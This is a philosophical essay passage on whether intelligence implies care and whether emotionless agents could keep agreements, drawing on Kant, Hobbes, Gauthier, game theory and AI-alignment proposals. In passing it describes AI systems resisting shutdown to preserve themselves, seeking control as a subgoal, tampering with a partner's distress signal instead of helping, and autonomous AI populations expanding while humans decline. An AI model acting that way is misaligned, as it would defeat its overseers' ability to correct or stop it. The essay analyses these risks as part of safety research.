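Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom's definition makes the thesis easier to defend, since being good at reaching goals gives little guidance about which goals to have.

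There is little sign that intelligence and concern for others tend to go together in people. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and psychopathy, narcissism or manipulativeness.

An indifferent mind that could make itself caring might still decline to. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the related case of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes and could alter itself to pursue happiness instead. It would correctly predict that it would be happy after the change and would never want to change back. But it would decline, because it judges every option by the number of cubes and the change would lead to fewer. They compare this to a pill that makes people obsessed with titanium cubes. Anyone who took the pill would be glad they had, but that doesn't give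 people a reason to take it.

The same argument applies to concern for others. An agent that doesn't care about suffering could understand it completely and still see no benefit in starting to care. Pearce would reply that such an agent can't have understood suffering completely. As with curiosity, the argument doesn't cover what a system might come to want during training.

### Where sympathy comes from

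If intelligence doesn't produce concern for others, something else must have produced it in people, and Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) offers an evolutionary explanation. He uses "empathy" for what he elsewhere calls empathic inference, and "sympathy" for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt.

He suggests that sympathy may have begun between mothers and children or between siblings. Relatives carry many of your genes, and what they want usually has something to do with their survival. A mother who winces when her child winces will help it with all sorts of problems, including ones her ancestors never met. Evolution could in principle have produced an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but that would have required some definition of wanting. Our ancestors' brains already imitated other minds to predict them, so sharing their feelings required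 only a small further change.

Concern for allies came next. Yudkowsky thinks the most formidable person is usually the one who can call on the most friends. Vampire bats have a specific urge to share blood with their partners, but someone who feels their friends' pleasure and pain will do them many kinds of favour and avoid making them angry.

The paperclip machine from his exchange with Pearce would need none of this. If it had to deal with people, it could model them as complicated machines and work out how to influence them. It might display a smile because smiling made them more helpful. It also wouldn't need to put its own mind into a state like theirs, since a computer can keep its model of another mind separate from its own state.

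The evolutionary story is plausible but partly guesswork. It relies on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Neuroscientists still dispute how much these cells have to do with human sympathy. The point about the paperclip machine doesn't depend on mirror neurons. It shows that an effective mind could lack sympathy, though an AI trained on human writing may be very different from that machine.

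### Kant's alternative

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could motivate action by itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man whose grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. Kant says that if the man still helps people because he sees that he should, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. A rational being that had never felt sympathy could help for the same reason.

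One of Kant's arguments that reason requires us to help others goes roughly like this:

1. A rational agent acts on principles. One such principle might be to ignore people in trouble whenever helping them brings no benefit.
2. A principle can justify what I do only if it would justify the same conduct in anyone else.
3. So I must be able to want everyone to act on it.
4. I may need help myself one day, so I can't want everyone to ignore people in trouble.
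5. I therefore have to reject the principle.

The fourth step is weak for a being so powerful that it would never need help. Kant also argues that we must never treat a rational being merely as a means, and this argument would cover that case. Some modern Kantians defend it by arguing that anyone who thinks their own goals are worth pursuing must value the ability to set goals, and must therefore value it in others too.

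A follower of Hume can reply that an agent can pursue its goals without thinking they are justified. The paperclip machine could accept that a stapler-making machine has equally good reason to make staplers, and still have no reason to help it. The disagreement is therefore about whether a capable agent has to see its goals as justified.

Good planning doesn't seem to require any such justification. Bostrom's view is compatible with Kant's on this point, since he grants that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. A Kantian could call such an agent intelligent but not fully rational.

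### Kennett on autism

Philosophers often explain the psychopath's indifference to morality by his lack of empathy. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Kennett argued that autistic people seem to lack empathy even more conspicuously, yet some still become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in the blog post *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010). She concluded that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports Kant's account of morality over Hume's, because they can work out what they owe to others and act on it. In her view, the psychopath's problem is that he doesn't treat reasons as binding.

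Her critics doubt that autistic people lack the kind of empathy that matters to Hume. The autistic boys in Alice Jones's study, for instance, reported ordinary concern for victims. If that is typical, autistic people's moral behaviour may rest on feeling after all. Some philosophers have drawn a much harsher conclusion from the same supposed deficit. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticises this line of argument. Deborah Barnbaum's version, the most extreme, excludes autistic people from the moral community altogether.

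Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett in 2008 that a devotion to rules can be emotional. Many autistic people have a strong need for order, and she thinks their moral concern may grow out of it. Kennett could answer that caring about consistent reasons is just what Kant had in mind. Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason produces.

Kennett's cases of autistic people are good evidence that a person can be decent without quickly recognizing what others think or feel. They can't show that reason alone is enough to make someone decent, because autistic people have plenty of emotions.

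### Cooperating without caring

Kant also describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper has a reason to cooperate with his customers, but this gives him no reason to care about them. If he could overcharge the child without anyone finding out, he would no longer have this reason to be honest.

Intelligence probably helps agents see self-interested reasons to treat others well, like the shopkeeper's. In 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published experiments in which people repeatedly played games that offered a quick gain from cheating and a larger long-term gain from cooperating. Groups with higher intelligence scores came to cooperate much more than groups with lower scores. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth towards others, had only a temporary effect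 on cooperation.

*Sympathetic Minds* allows that aliens without sympathy might trade with us and keep treaties because they feared reprisals. Kant similarly thought that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a state. But according to the paper, such aliens would treat us, and each other, only as means to an end.

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might be kind to us because they depended on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines this idea in evolutionary terms. If AI systems sometimes fail and people prefer to restore the helpful ones, selection can favour helpfulness even when being helpful slows the systems' spread in normal times. But a population of AI systems that was autonomous enough could keep expanding while humans declined.

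Bostrom describes one way self-interest could lead an agent to value keeping its word for its own sake. If others could inspect the agent's goals, they might refuse to deal with it unless it held this value, which would give it a reason to adopt it. This would still fall short of caring about them, since they might require only reliability.

### Why AI researchers argue about this

If concern came with intelligence, companies could make AI systems safe by making them more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people have often used this argument to justify racing towards superintelligence. If it doesn't, someone has to build concern in, ideally before a system is too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that designers who knew how could make an AI that cared about human values, but they think developers in a hurry are very unlikely to make one by luck.

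### Maternal instincts

The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton argued that any intelligent agent will soon adopt the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, because these help with almost any other goal, and that people won't be able to keep a much more intelligent system submissive. He based the proposal on the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother.

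He told Zhao (2025) that evolution shaped those instincts very strongly, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. He also expects most caring AIs to keep their instincts, even if they could remove them, because they wouldn't want us to die. This applies the titanium cube argument to a goal that is good for us, since an agent that already cares has a reason to go on caring.

Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do this technically. In a later talk in Toronto, reported in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects that the idea frames the relationship between people and AI wrongly, and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses a similar worry, that a distorted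 form of AI care could spoil people and make them passive. Good human caregivers, by contrast, try to help people become able to care for others.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems that can act only to achieve set objectives, within built-in limits such as empathy, obedience and not running people over. He compares these limits to instincts, and notes that parental instincts also lead people to protect helpless animals of other species. But people also eat some of those species, so the comparison offers only limited reassurance.

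Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a version of the idea in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned. A "child" network can serve them or earn reward from its own task. During training, a "mother" network judges the actions the child proposes, and the child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable the action and its later consequences are for the person affected. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline, replacing the water scores 1. Doing the child's own task scores 0.2 because it harms nobody yet but leaves too little time to help safely.

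After training, the mother network is removed, and a veto blocks any action that scores below 0.5 whenever an acceptable one exists. Balogh reports no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. If the system instead multiplied each action's reward by its score, a large enough reward could outweigh a low score. A harmful action with a score of 0.2 and a reward of 10 would count for 2 and lose to a harmless action worth 5, but with a reward of 100 it would count for 20 and be chosen.

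But the part of the network that chooses among the permitted actions still pursues only its own reward, so the veto works more like LeCun's built-in limits than like a mother's love. Hinton is relying on such a network choosing to keep the mechanism, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would.

### Copying human social instincts

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, studies how the brain produces concern for others, partly so that engineers could copy the process. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives and generates rewards. Concern for others is hard to explain on this view because the innate part has no built-in way to identify which pattern in the cortex will come to mean "my friend is in pain".

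In a 2024 online sketch, he suggested a solution. Innate detectors respond to signs of other people, such as faces and voices, and the brain learns to predict when these detectors will respond. The innate part can use these predictions to detect when a thought is about a person. Thinking of the person's pain also sets off a faint version of one's own reaction to pain. The two signals together can produce a distinct response, such as a wish to help. An engineer who understood this circuit could try to give an AI a similar source of reward.

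Byrnes's account is a hypothesis that needs testing in both brains and machines. He designed it for AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, because he doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence. If he is wrong, there may be no obvious place for such a circuit in the first very powerful systems.

### Making machines vulnerable

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that most work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising feelings and acting sympathetic, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour. They think an AI needs to be vulnerable itself before it can be fully empathic. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, co-author Damasio explains that engineers would give a machine internal variables representing its own health and make it try to keep them in balance. The machine would then have to act as if harm to others were happening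 to itself.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version. One simulated agent has food, and its partner can't reach any. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent that doesn't get food has a one-in-ten chance of going from high to low energy. Each agent has a "drive", which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and the learning agent gets a reward when its drive falls. In some versions the partner's drive counts at half weight:

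$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5 \, D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the agent is well fed and its partner is hungry. Passing food gives the agent a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.29. If only its own drive counts, it gains nothing by passing food, so it eats. If its partner's drive also counts, relieving the partner's hunger brings a gain of about 1.47, so it shares. The researchers trained agents under four conditions.

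| Condition | Can observe the partner's hunger | Partner's hunger counts | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Did much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shared often, more than necessary |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Shared mainly when the partner was hungry |

The table illustrates the difference between understanding and caring well, but the design of this first experiment almost guaranteed the result. Nothing in the first two conditions rewarded sharing, so the agents could not have learned to do it. The study's two more complicated worlds are slightly more informative. In one of them, either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it, and helping still appeared only when the agents' drives were coupled.

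The researchers also had agents infer a partner's hunger from its expression. Each agent learned how its own expressions matched its hunger, then used that to interpret its partner's expressions. This worked because all the agents expressed hunger in the same way. A machine doesn't express hunger the way a person does, so it would have to learn about us by some other method.

A more serious objection is that a machine with its own health to protect has a new reason to resist being switched off. Also, with a weight of 0.5, when both agents are hungry, the one with the food does better at first by feeding itself. Hinton wants AI to care more about us than about itself, which would correspond to a weight above 1. And an agent whose goal is to lower its partner's distress signal might find it easier to change the signal directly than to help the partner.

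Current language models are a discouraging starting point. Roshni Lulla, a psychologist quoted by Crable, finds that a little prompting is enough to make them adopt psychopathic or manipulative personalities, whereas prompting them to be especially kind leaves them "just kind of neutral". Her tests covered only prompting, so they don't show what training could achieve.

### Spite, favouritism and revenge

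Anyone who copies human emotions has to decide which ones to copy. In Byrnes's sketch, a person's response to someone else's pain depends on whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy's pain can be rewarding. *Sympathetic Minds* likewise describes people who feel for their friends and can kill those they have designated enemies without a qualm.

In a 2006 brain-scanning study, Tania Singer and colleagues had 32 volunteers watch people receive painful shocks. Some of those people had earlier played a money game fairly and others unfairly. The male volunteers' brains showed much less sign of empathy for the unfair players than for the fair ones. Areas associated with reward became active instead, and were more active in men who said they wanted revenge.

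Kindness to one person can be unfair to others. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told volunteers about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for help from a charity. The volunteers could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective did so, compared with about three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. A machine with maternal instincts might likewise favor its own user unfairly over everyone else.

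Engineers don't have to copy every human emotion and could try to include compassion while leaving out spite, but the two may be hard to separate cleanly. Resentment makes people vengeful, but it also makes them refuse unfair offers and punish cheats, even when doing so leaves them worse off. A machine that could never resent anything might be gentler than a person but much easier to exploit.

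## Could beings without emotions keep agreements?

Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that people don't have to be good to live under a common law, and that even a race of devils could organise a state "as long as they can think." Each devil wants laws that protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. Kant's solution is to set the devils' selfish powers against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. For instance, an auditor who earns a bonus for every theft he discovers might deter a treasurer from stealing taxes.

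Kant's devils have hostile intentions, but nothing suggests that they lack emotions. He claimed that a state can do without goodwill, which doesn't settle whether it also needs fear, anger or guilt. He was confident that such a state was possible, but he didn't explain in any detail how to set one up.

Hume had described the difficulty half a century earlier, with two farmers who don't care about each other. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other. But once the first farmer has harvested his corn, he has no reason to help his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him either, so both lose their harvests. This is a commitment problem: everyone would gain if a promise were kept, but someone will later have reason to break it. Greater intelligence doesn't help the farmers, because it only lets the neighbour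 foresee the betrayal sooner.

### Fear of punishment

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that only force could solve this problem. Whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are "too weak to bridle men's ambition, avarice, anger, and other passions". He concluded that people need a sovereign who can make the punishment for breaking a promise greater than the benefit. If a cheat gains 100 and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than 400 to deter him.

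Hobbes considered relying on people who take pride in keeping their word, but he thought there were too few of them. "The passion to be reckoned upon is fear," he wrote. But a being could respond to the threat of a fine without being afraid. With a fine of 500 and the same odds, it would expect to lose 125 by cheating and gain only 100, so it would keep its promise. Such a being might even be easier to govern than a person, because most of the passions Hobbes mentions are reasons people break promises. A man in a rage may attack someone although he knows he will hang for it.

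Enforcement takes a lot of work, however. Somebody has to detect the cheating, hear the case and collect the fine, and somebody else has to watch these officials. The sovereign's own promises are a further problem, since nobody stands above him to enforce them. Hobbes held that the sovereign makes no agreement with his subjects and so can't break one, but this still leaves the subjects with no way to hold him to his promises.

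### Choosing to be trustworthy

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that rational agents could often keep their bargains without a sovereign to enforce them. His argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A standard set of payoffs follows.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
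|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

You do better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same is true for the other player, so two players who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Gauthier thought that a rational agent would therefore change its disposition. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else, while a "straightforward maximiser" always does what benefits it most at the time. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides Gauthier's argument into two stages. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because an agent that has it does best when dealing with similar agents. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to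 act on it.

The first stage depends on how well agents can recognise one another. Suppose that a share $r$ of the population is constrained. Two constrained agents recognise each other with probability $p$ and then cooperate, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained agent with probability $q$. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + 2pr - q(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 4qr$$

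and the constrained agents do better when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{3}{2} + \frac{1}{2r}.$$

If recognition succeeds 80% of the time and deception 20% of the time, the ratio on the left is 4, and constrained agents do better as long as they make up more than a fifth of the population. If they make up half, they average 1.7 against 1.4 for the others. If they make up a tenth, they average 0.98 against 1.08, because they meet too few of their own kind to offset their losses from being cheated. So a trustworthy minority could struggle to establish itself unless its members were very good at recognizing one another or dealt mostly with one another.

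Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model to allow for accidental exploitation but still found the argument defective. He suggested it might hold only for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a strategy, each agent has a reason to appear constrained and then defect.

Critics also object to the second stage. It might be rational to become the sort of farmer who returns favours, yet still irrational to help with the neighbour's corn tomorrow. Gauthier's answer, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation* describes it, was that an interaction can't be fully rational if some people could have benefited more without making anyone else worse off. Whether or not keeping agreements counts as rational, emotionless beings could do it if they could alter themselves to keep their bargains reliably. They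 would also have to convince others that they had made the change.

### Anger over a briefcase

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions change people's incentives and let others see the change. In his account, as summarised in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt holds people back when cheating would benefit them, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so brings them more harm than benefit. Because other people know this, they are more willing to trust someone capable of guilt and less willing to cheat someone capable of anger.

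In Frank's best-known example, Jones owns a leather briefcase worth $200 and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings, leaving him $100 worse off than if he did nothing. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Jones is known for his temper and would give up a week's pay to see Smith in jail, Smith will leave the briefcase alone. Jones then keeps it without having to go to court or lose any earnings.

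For this to work, Smith has to know about the temper beforehand, and Jones must not be able to fake it easily. Frank thinks blushes, tones of voice and facial expressions help because people can't fully control them. In 1993 he published an experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in which strangers talked for half an hour and then played a single prisoner's dilemma in private. Players whom others had expected to defect did so about twice as often as players in general. People can evidently tell something about a stranger's trustworthiness, although the players were often wrong.

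There is also some evidence that guilt affects how people bargain. In 2003 Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au found that among people who had made equally selfish offers in a bargaining game, those who felt guilty afterward were much more likely to make a generous offer a week later.

Frank's argument is the most serious objection to an emotionless society, because he identifies something useful that a calculating agent seems unable to do. But Jones has at least three options for protecting his briefcase without getting angry.

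Jones could look further ahead. If letting Smith off would encourage another theft, going to court also protects Jones's next briefcase. If each briefcase is worth $200, losing $100 now is worthwhile if it prevents a theft that would otherwise be more than 50% likely.

Jones could also post a bond by giving a friend $150 to keep if Jones ever fails to prosecute a thief. Letting Smith off would then cost Jones another $150, so he would rather lose $100 by going to court. But after a theft, Jones could offer his friend $50 to forget the arrangement and return the rest. Jones would lose $50 instead of $100, and the friend would be $50 richer. Smith can foresee this and steal the briefcase anyway. The bond works only if the friend can't or won't renegotiate, perhaps because he holds bonds for many people and would lose their business. A furious person is hard to bargain with, so anger has an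 advantage over many written commitments.

The most direct substitute for emotion is a fixed rule. If Jones could rewire himself to prosecute every thief, even at a loss, and could prove that he had done so, Smith would have the same reason to stay away. Such a rule needn't be an emotion, even in the functional sense, because it can trigger one action without any lasting change in attention or learning. Frank's argument therefore shows that agents benefit from being able to commit themselves in ways others can see. People can't inspect or rewrite one another's brains, so emotions may be the best way they have to do this.

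Anger also does harm that such a rule could avoid. If Smith doesn't know about Jones's temper, he steals the briefcase, Jones retaliates, and both men end up worse off than if Jones had let the theft go. Two families can feud for generations even when each knows that the other will avenge any insult. A designer could limit the rule to thefts, cap the cost of following it, and tell everyone about it in advance.

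### Meeting again

Commitment devices are less necessary when the players will meet again, because each can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Let $w$ be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It combines the chance that there will be a next round with the player's patience. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, while one who defects now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

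$$\frac{3}{1-w} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-w$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4w$, so $w$ must be at least one half. With a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 in total and defecting 14. With a weight of 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25. No harsher threat within the game would lower the requirement, because a player who defects can always get at least 1 per round. The requirement is higher under a milder strategy such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. A defector can then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, so cooperating does at least as well only if $w$ is at least two thirds.

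This calculation requires patience but not emotion. A person who knows that a friendship is worth more than 50 pounds may still steal the money in a moment of temptation, whereas an agent that weighed the future consistently would not steal it.

If players sometimes defect by mistake, they need to be able to forgive. Under permanent punishment, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good, and two players using tit for tat would take turns punishing each other. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that a more generous version of tit for tat does better. With these payoffs and a long game ahead, a player can forgive about one in three defections at random without making defection profitable. So forgiveness can be useful even to an agent that feels no resentment.

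Cooperation is harder to sustain when both players know which round is last. If the game ends after round 100, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change this, they defect then as well, and so on back to the beginning. People don't usually behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two researchers had two colleagues play the game 100 times in a row in early 1950, and both colleagues cooperated in 60 of the rounds.

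A little uncertainty can keep players cooperating even without emotion. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues proved that if each player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, two selfish players will cooperate for most of a long enough game, because each wants to preserve the other's doubt. The backward reasoning only works if the players are certain of each other's selfishness, and clever beings might take care to avoid that certainty. They could also avoid fixing an end date.

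Agreements are harder to keep in large groups. If one farmer in a village of 100 stops maintaining the shared irrigation channel, the other 99 would punish one another as well as him by neglecting it too. They need a penalty aimed at him, but whoever imposes it bears the burden while everyone benefits, so each villager would prefer to leave it to somebody else.

Anger can help people keep agreements. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a game in groups of four, where each player could contribute money to a shared project. The groups changed after every round, so nobody met the same person twice. When players could pay to reduce the earnings of free-riders, who contributed little, more than 80% did so at least once, although they would never benefit from it. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. The students said that free-riding would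 make them angry.

But angry people don't reliably punish the right person. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world, and in some of them players often punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves. Calculating villagers could instead pay a warden out of a common fund, as many human villages do. They would then need to make sure everyone paid into the fund and the warden did his job, which raises Hobbes's problem of who watches the officials again.

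Repeated interaction can also settle into many outcomes besides cooperation. Always defecting remains an equilibrium however much the players value the future, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Game theorists have proved that many arrangements between full cooperation and constant defection are stable too, including very unfair ones. Intelligent agents can see that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, but they may disagree about how to share the gains. Emotion doesn't solve this either. Outrage helps keep bribery rare where it is already rare, but people tend to excuse it where nearly every official takes bribes.

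### Contracts and reputation

Two beings who will meet only once still have a reason to keep an agreement if others they may deal with later will hear what they did. Hobbes makes a version of this argument against a character he calls the Fool, who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody is safe without allies. A man who breaks his word can join a group only if its members are mistaken about him, and he can't reasonably stake his life on their staying mistaken.

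Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1998 that, in a simple model, reputation can sustain helping only if the chance of knowing someone's record is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 4 to the receiver, that chance must be greater than a quarter.

Buyers can judge a seller by his record, with little regard to his feelings. In a study published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay dealer in old postcards sell matched lots, some under his own highly rated name and some under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under his established name. But a cheat can start again under a new name, and a trader who is about to retire has little reason to protect his record.

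A written contract states what each party owes, so a court can tell whether someone has cheated. But no contract covers everything. An employer can specify a nurse's hours much more easily than how patiently she listens. Guilt and kindness lead people to do some of what contracts leave out. Emotionless beings would have to monitor more, write longer contracts or avoid arrangements that depended on effort nobody could observe. They might still have a society, but it would probably waste more effort on checking than ours does.

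### Reading each other's code

Some minds could show each other exactly how they will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is in "program equilibrium" if neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switched to a program that always defects would get only 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, without courts, reputations or future rounds. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy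 would make the other defect against it.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements.

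It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$". The theorem says that if a formal system (one that includes basic arithmetic) can prove $\Box P \to P$, then it can prove $P$. The argument then goes as follows:

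1. Let $P$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. By its design, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.
3. Its opponent is FairBot, so if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true. The system can verify this from the code, which means that it can prove $\Box P \to P$.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$.
5. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

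Two versions of FairBot will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different systems of logic. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same result and treats a pair of FairBots as a stable equilibrium.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. The paper defends this with the example of a cold virus, which could be described as "cooperating" by not making its host sicker, though nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by infecting friends.

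The example works because hardly anyone cares about viruses. PrudentBot would treat a trusting child the same way unless its payoffs included the child's welfare. Program equilibrium can therefore make agents trustworthy towards those who can check on them, as devils might be able to, but it doesn't protect anyone who trusts without checking.

Barasz and colleagues do not claim that rational agents in general will cooperate in a single round. Their programs have to exchange code with perfect reliability, and the search for a proof could take impossibly long. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* partly solves the proof-search problem by proving a version of the theorem for agents with limited time and memory. Reliable exchange is harder to ensure because a cheat could show one program and run another, so somebody has to verify that the two match. Even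 with honest disclosure, a large neural network may be too complicated for anyone to prove what it will do.

Bargaining is also a problem for programs like FairBot, which can disagree about which outcome to choose in games with several good ones. Barasz and colleagues think it is much easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose if no majority forms. Among people, such failures can lead to war, and the mathematical problem does not depend on anyone being angry.

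### People with less guilt

Highly psychopathic people feel little guilt, so they offer a partial test of Frank's theory. If guilt sustains cooperation, they should cooperate less. In 2007 James Rilling and colleagues had volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and those with more psychopathic traits, particularly the men, defected more often. In 2008 Andreas Mokros and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders cooperated less than healthy men and made more money, which suggests that nobody in the game punished them effectively.

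But Cathy Spatz Widom had found in 1976 that psychopathic men cooperated about as often as others did. Studies of the ultimatum game also conflict. In 2010 Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira reported that students with more psychopathic traits accepted unfair offers more often, as one would expect if they felt less insulted. The same year, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that prisoners with psychopathy and low anxiety refused such offers more often.

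In a 2013 study, Matthew Gervais and colleagues had students talk to strangers and then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with them. Callous and manipulative students defected more, but mainly against partners who had interrupted them a lot or had little in common with them. They cooperated more with people who might make worthwhile allies. This is roughly how a calculating agent would behave, and it suggests that reduced guilt matters most when a relationship has no future.

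All of this is weak evidence about beings without emotions, since people with psychopathy still have some emotions. Many are also impulsive, which is a serious handicap in a game that rewards patience. An emotionless agent with a good memory and a steady concern for the future could keep agreements much more reliably.

### Where emotion is dispensable

Agents can trust one another without emotion if they expect to keep dealing with each other and can see who cheated, if an enforcer can make cheating not worthwhile without using too many resources, or if they can verify each other's intentions. A traveller who will never return to a town can still make a contract there if a court will enforce it, and two programs that can read each other's code can trust each other without a court.

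Emotion has its clearest advantage when strangers deal with each other only once, can't read each other's code, and know that nobody will ever hold them to account. Someone with a conscience may keep a promise even then, whereas a straightforward maximiser won't. But a conscience helps bring about the agreement only if the other party can detect it, and people do this imperfectly. A society of very intelligent beings could also make such dealings rare.

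Setting up the arrangements may be harder than living under them. The first court needs judges who refuse bribes, and the first record of reputations needs people who report honestly, before anyone can punish them for failing to. Humans already had guilt, anger and loyalty when they built these institutions, so we can't tell from history whether calculation alone would have been enough. Kant expected states to begin with force, which selfish beings can supply. Beings designed from the start with code that others can read could skip much of this stage. A solitary, purely calculating species that evolved with minds others couldn't read would have a much harder time, and might never establish contracts at all.

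## Would a society without emotions still have politics?

Beings who can keep agreements still have to decide what to agree on, and they need politics to do that as long as their aims or beliefs differ. The fourth step in the case for an emotionless society is the claim that political conflict comes from emotion, which is partly true of human beings.

### How much of human politics is emotional?

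In an experiment published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted Bristol schoolboys into two groups at random, but told them the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. The boys favoured their own group, and they often gave it less than they could have when doing so put it further ahead of the other group.

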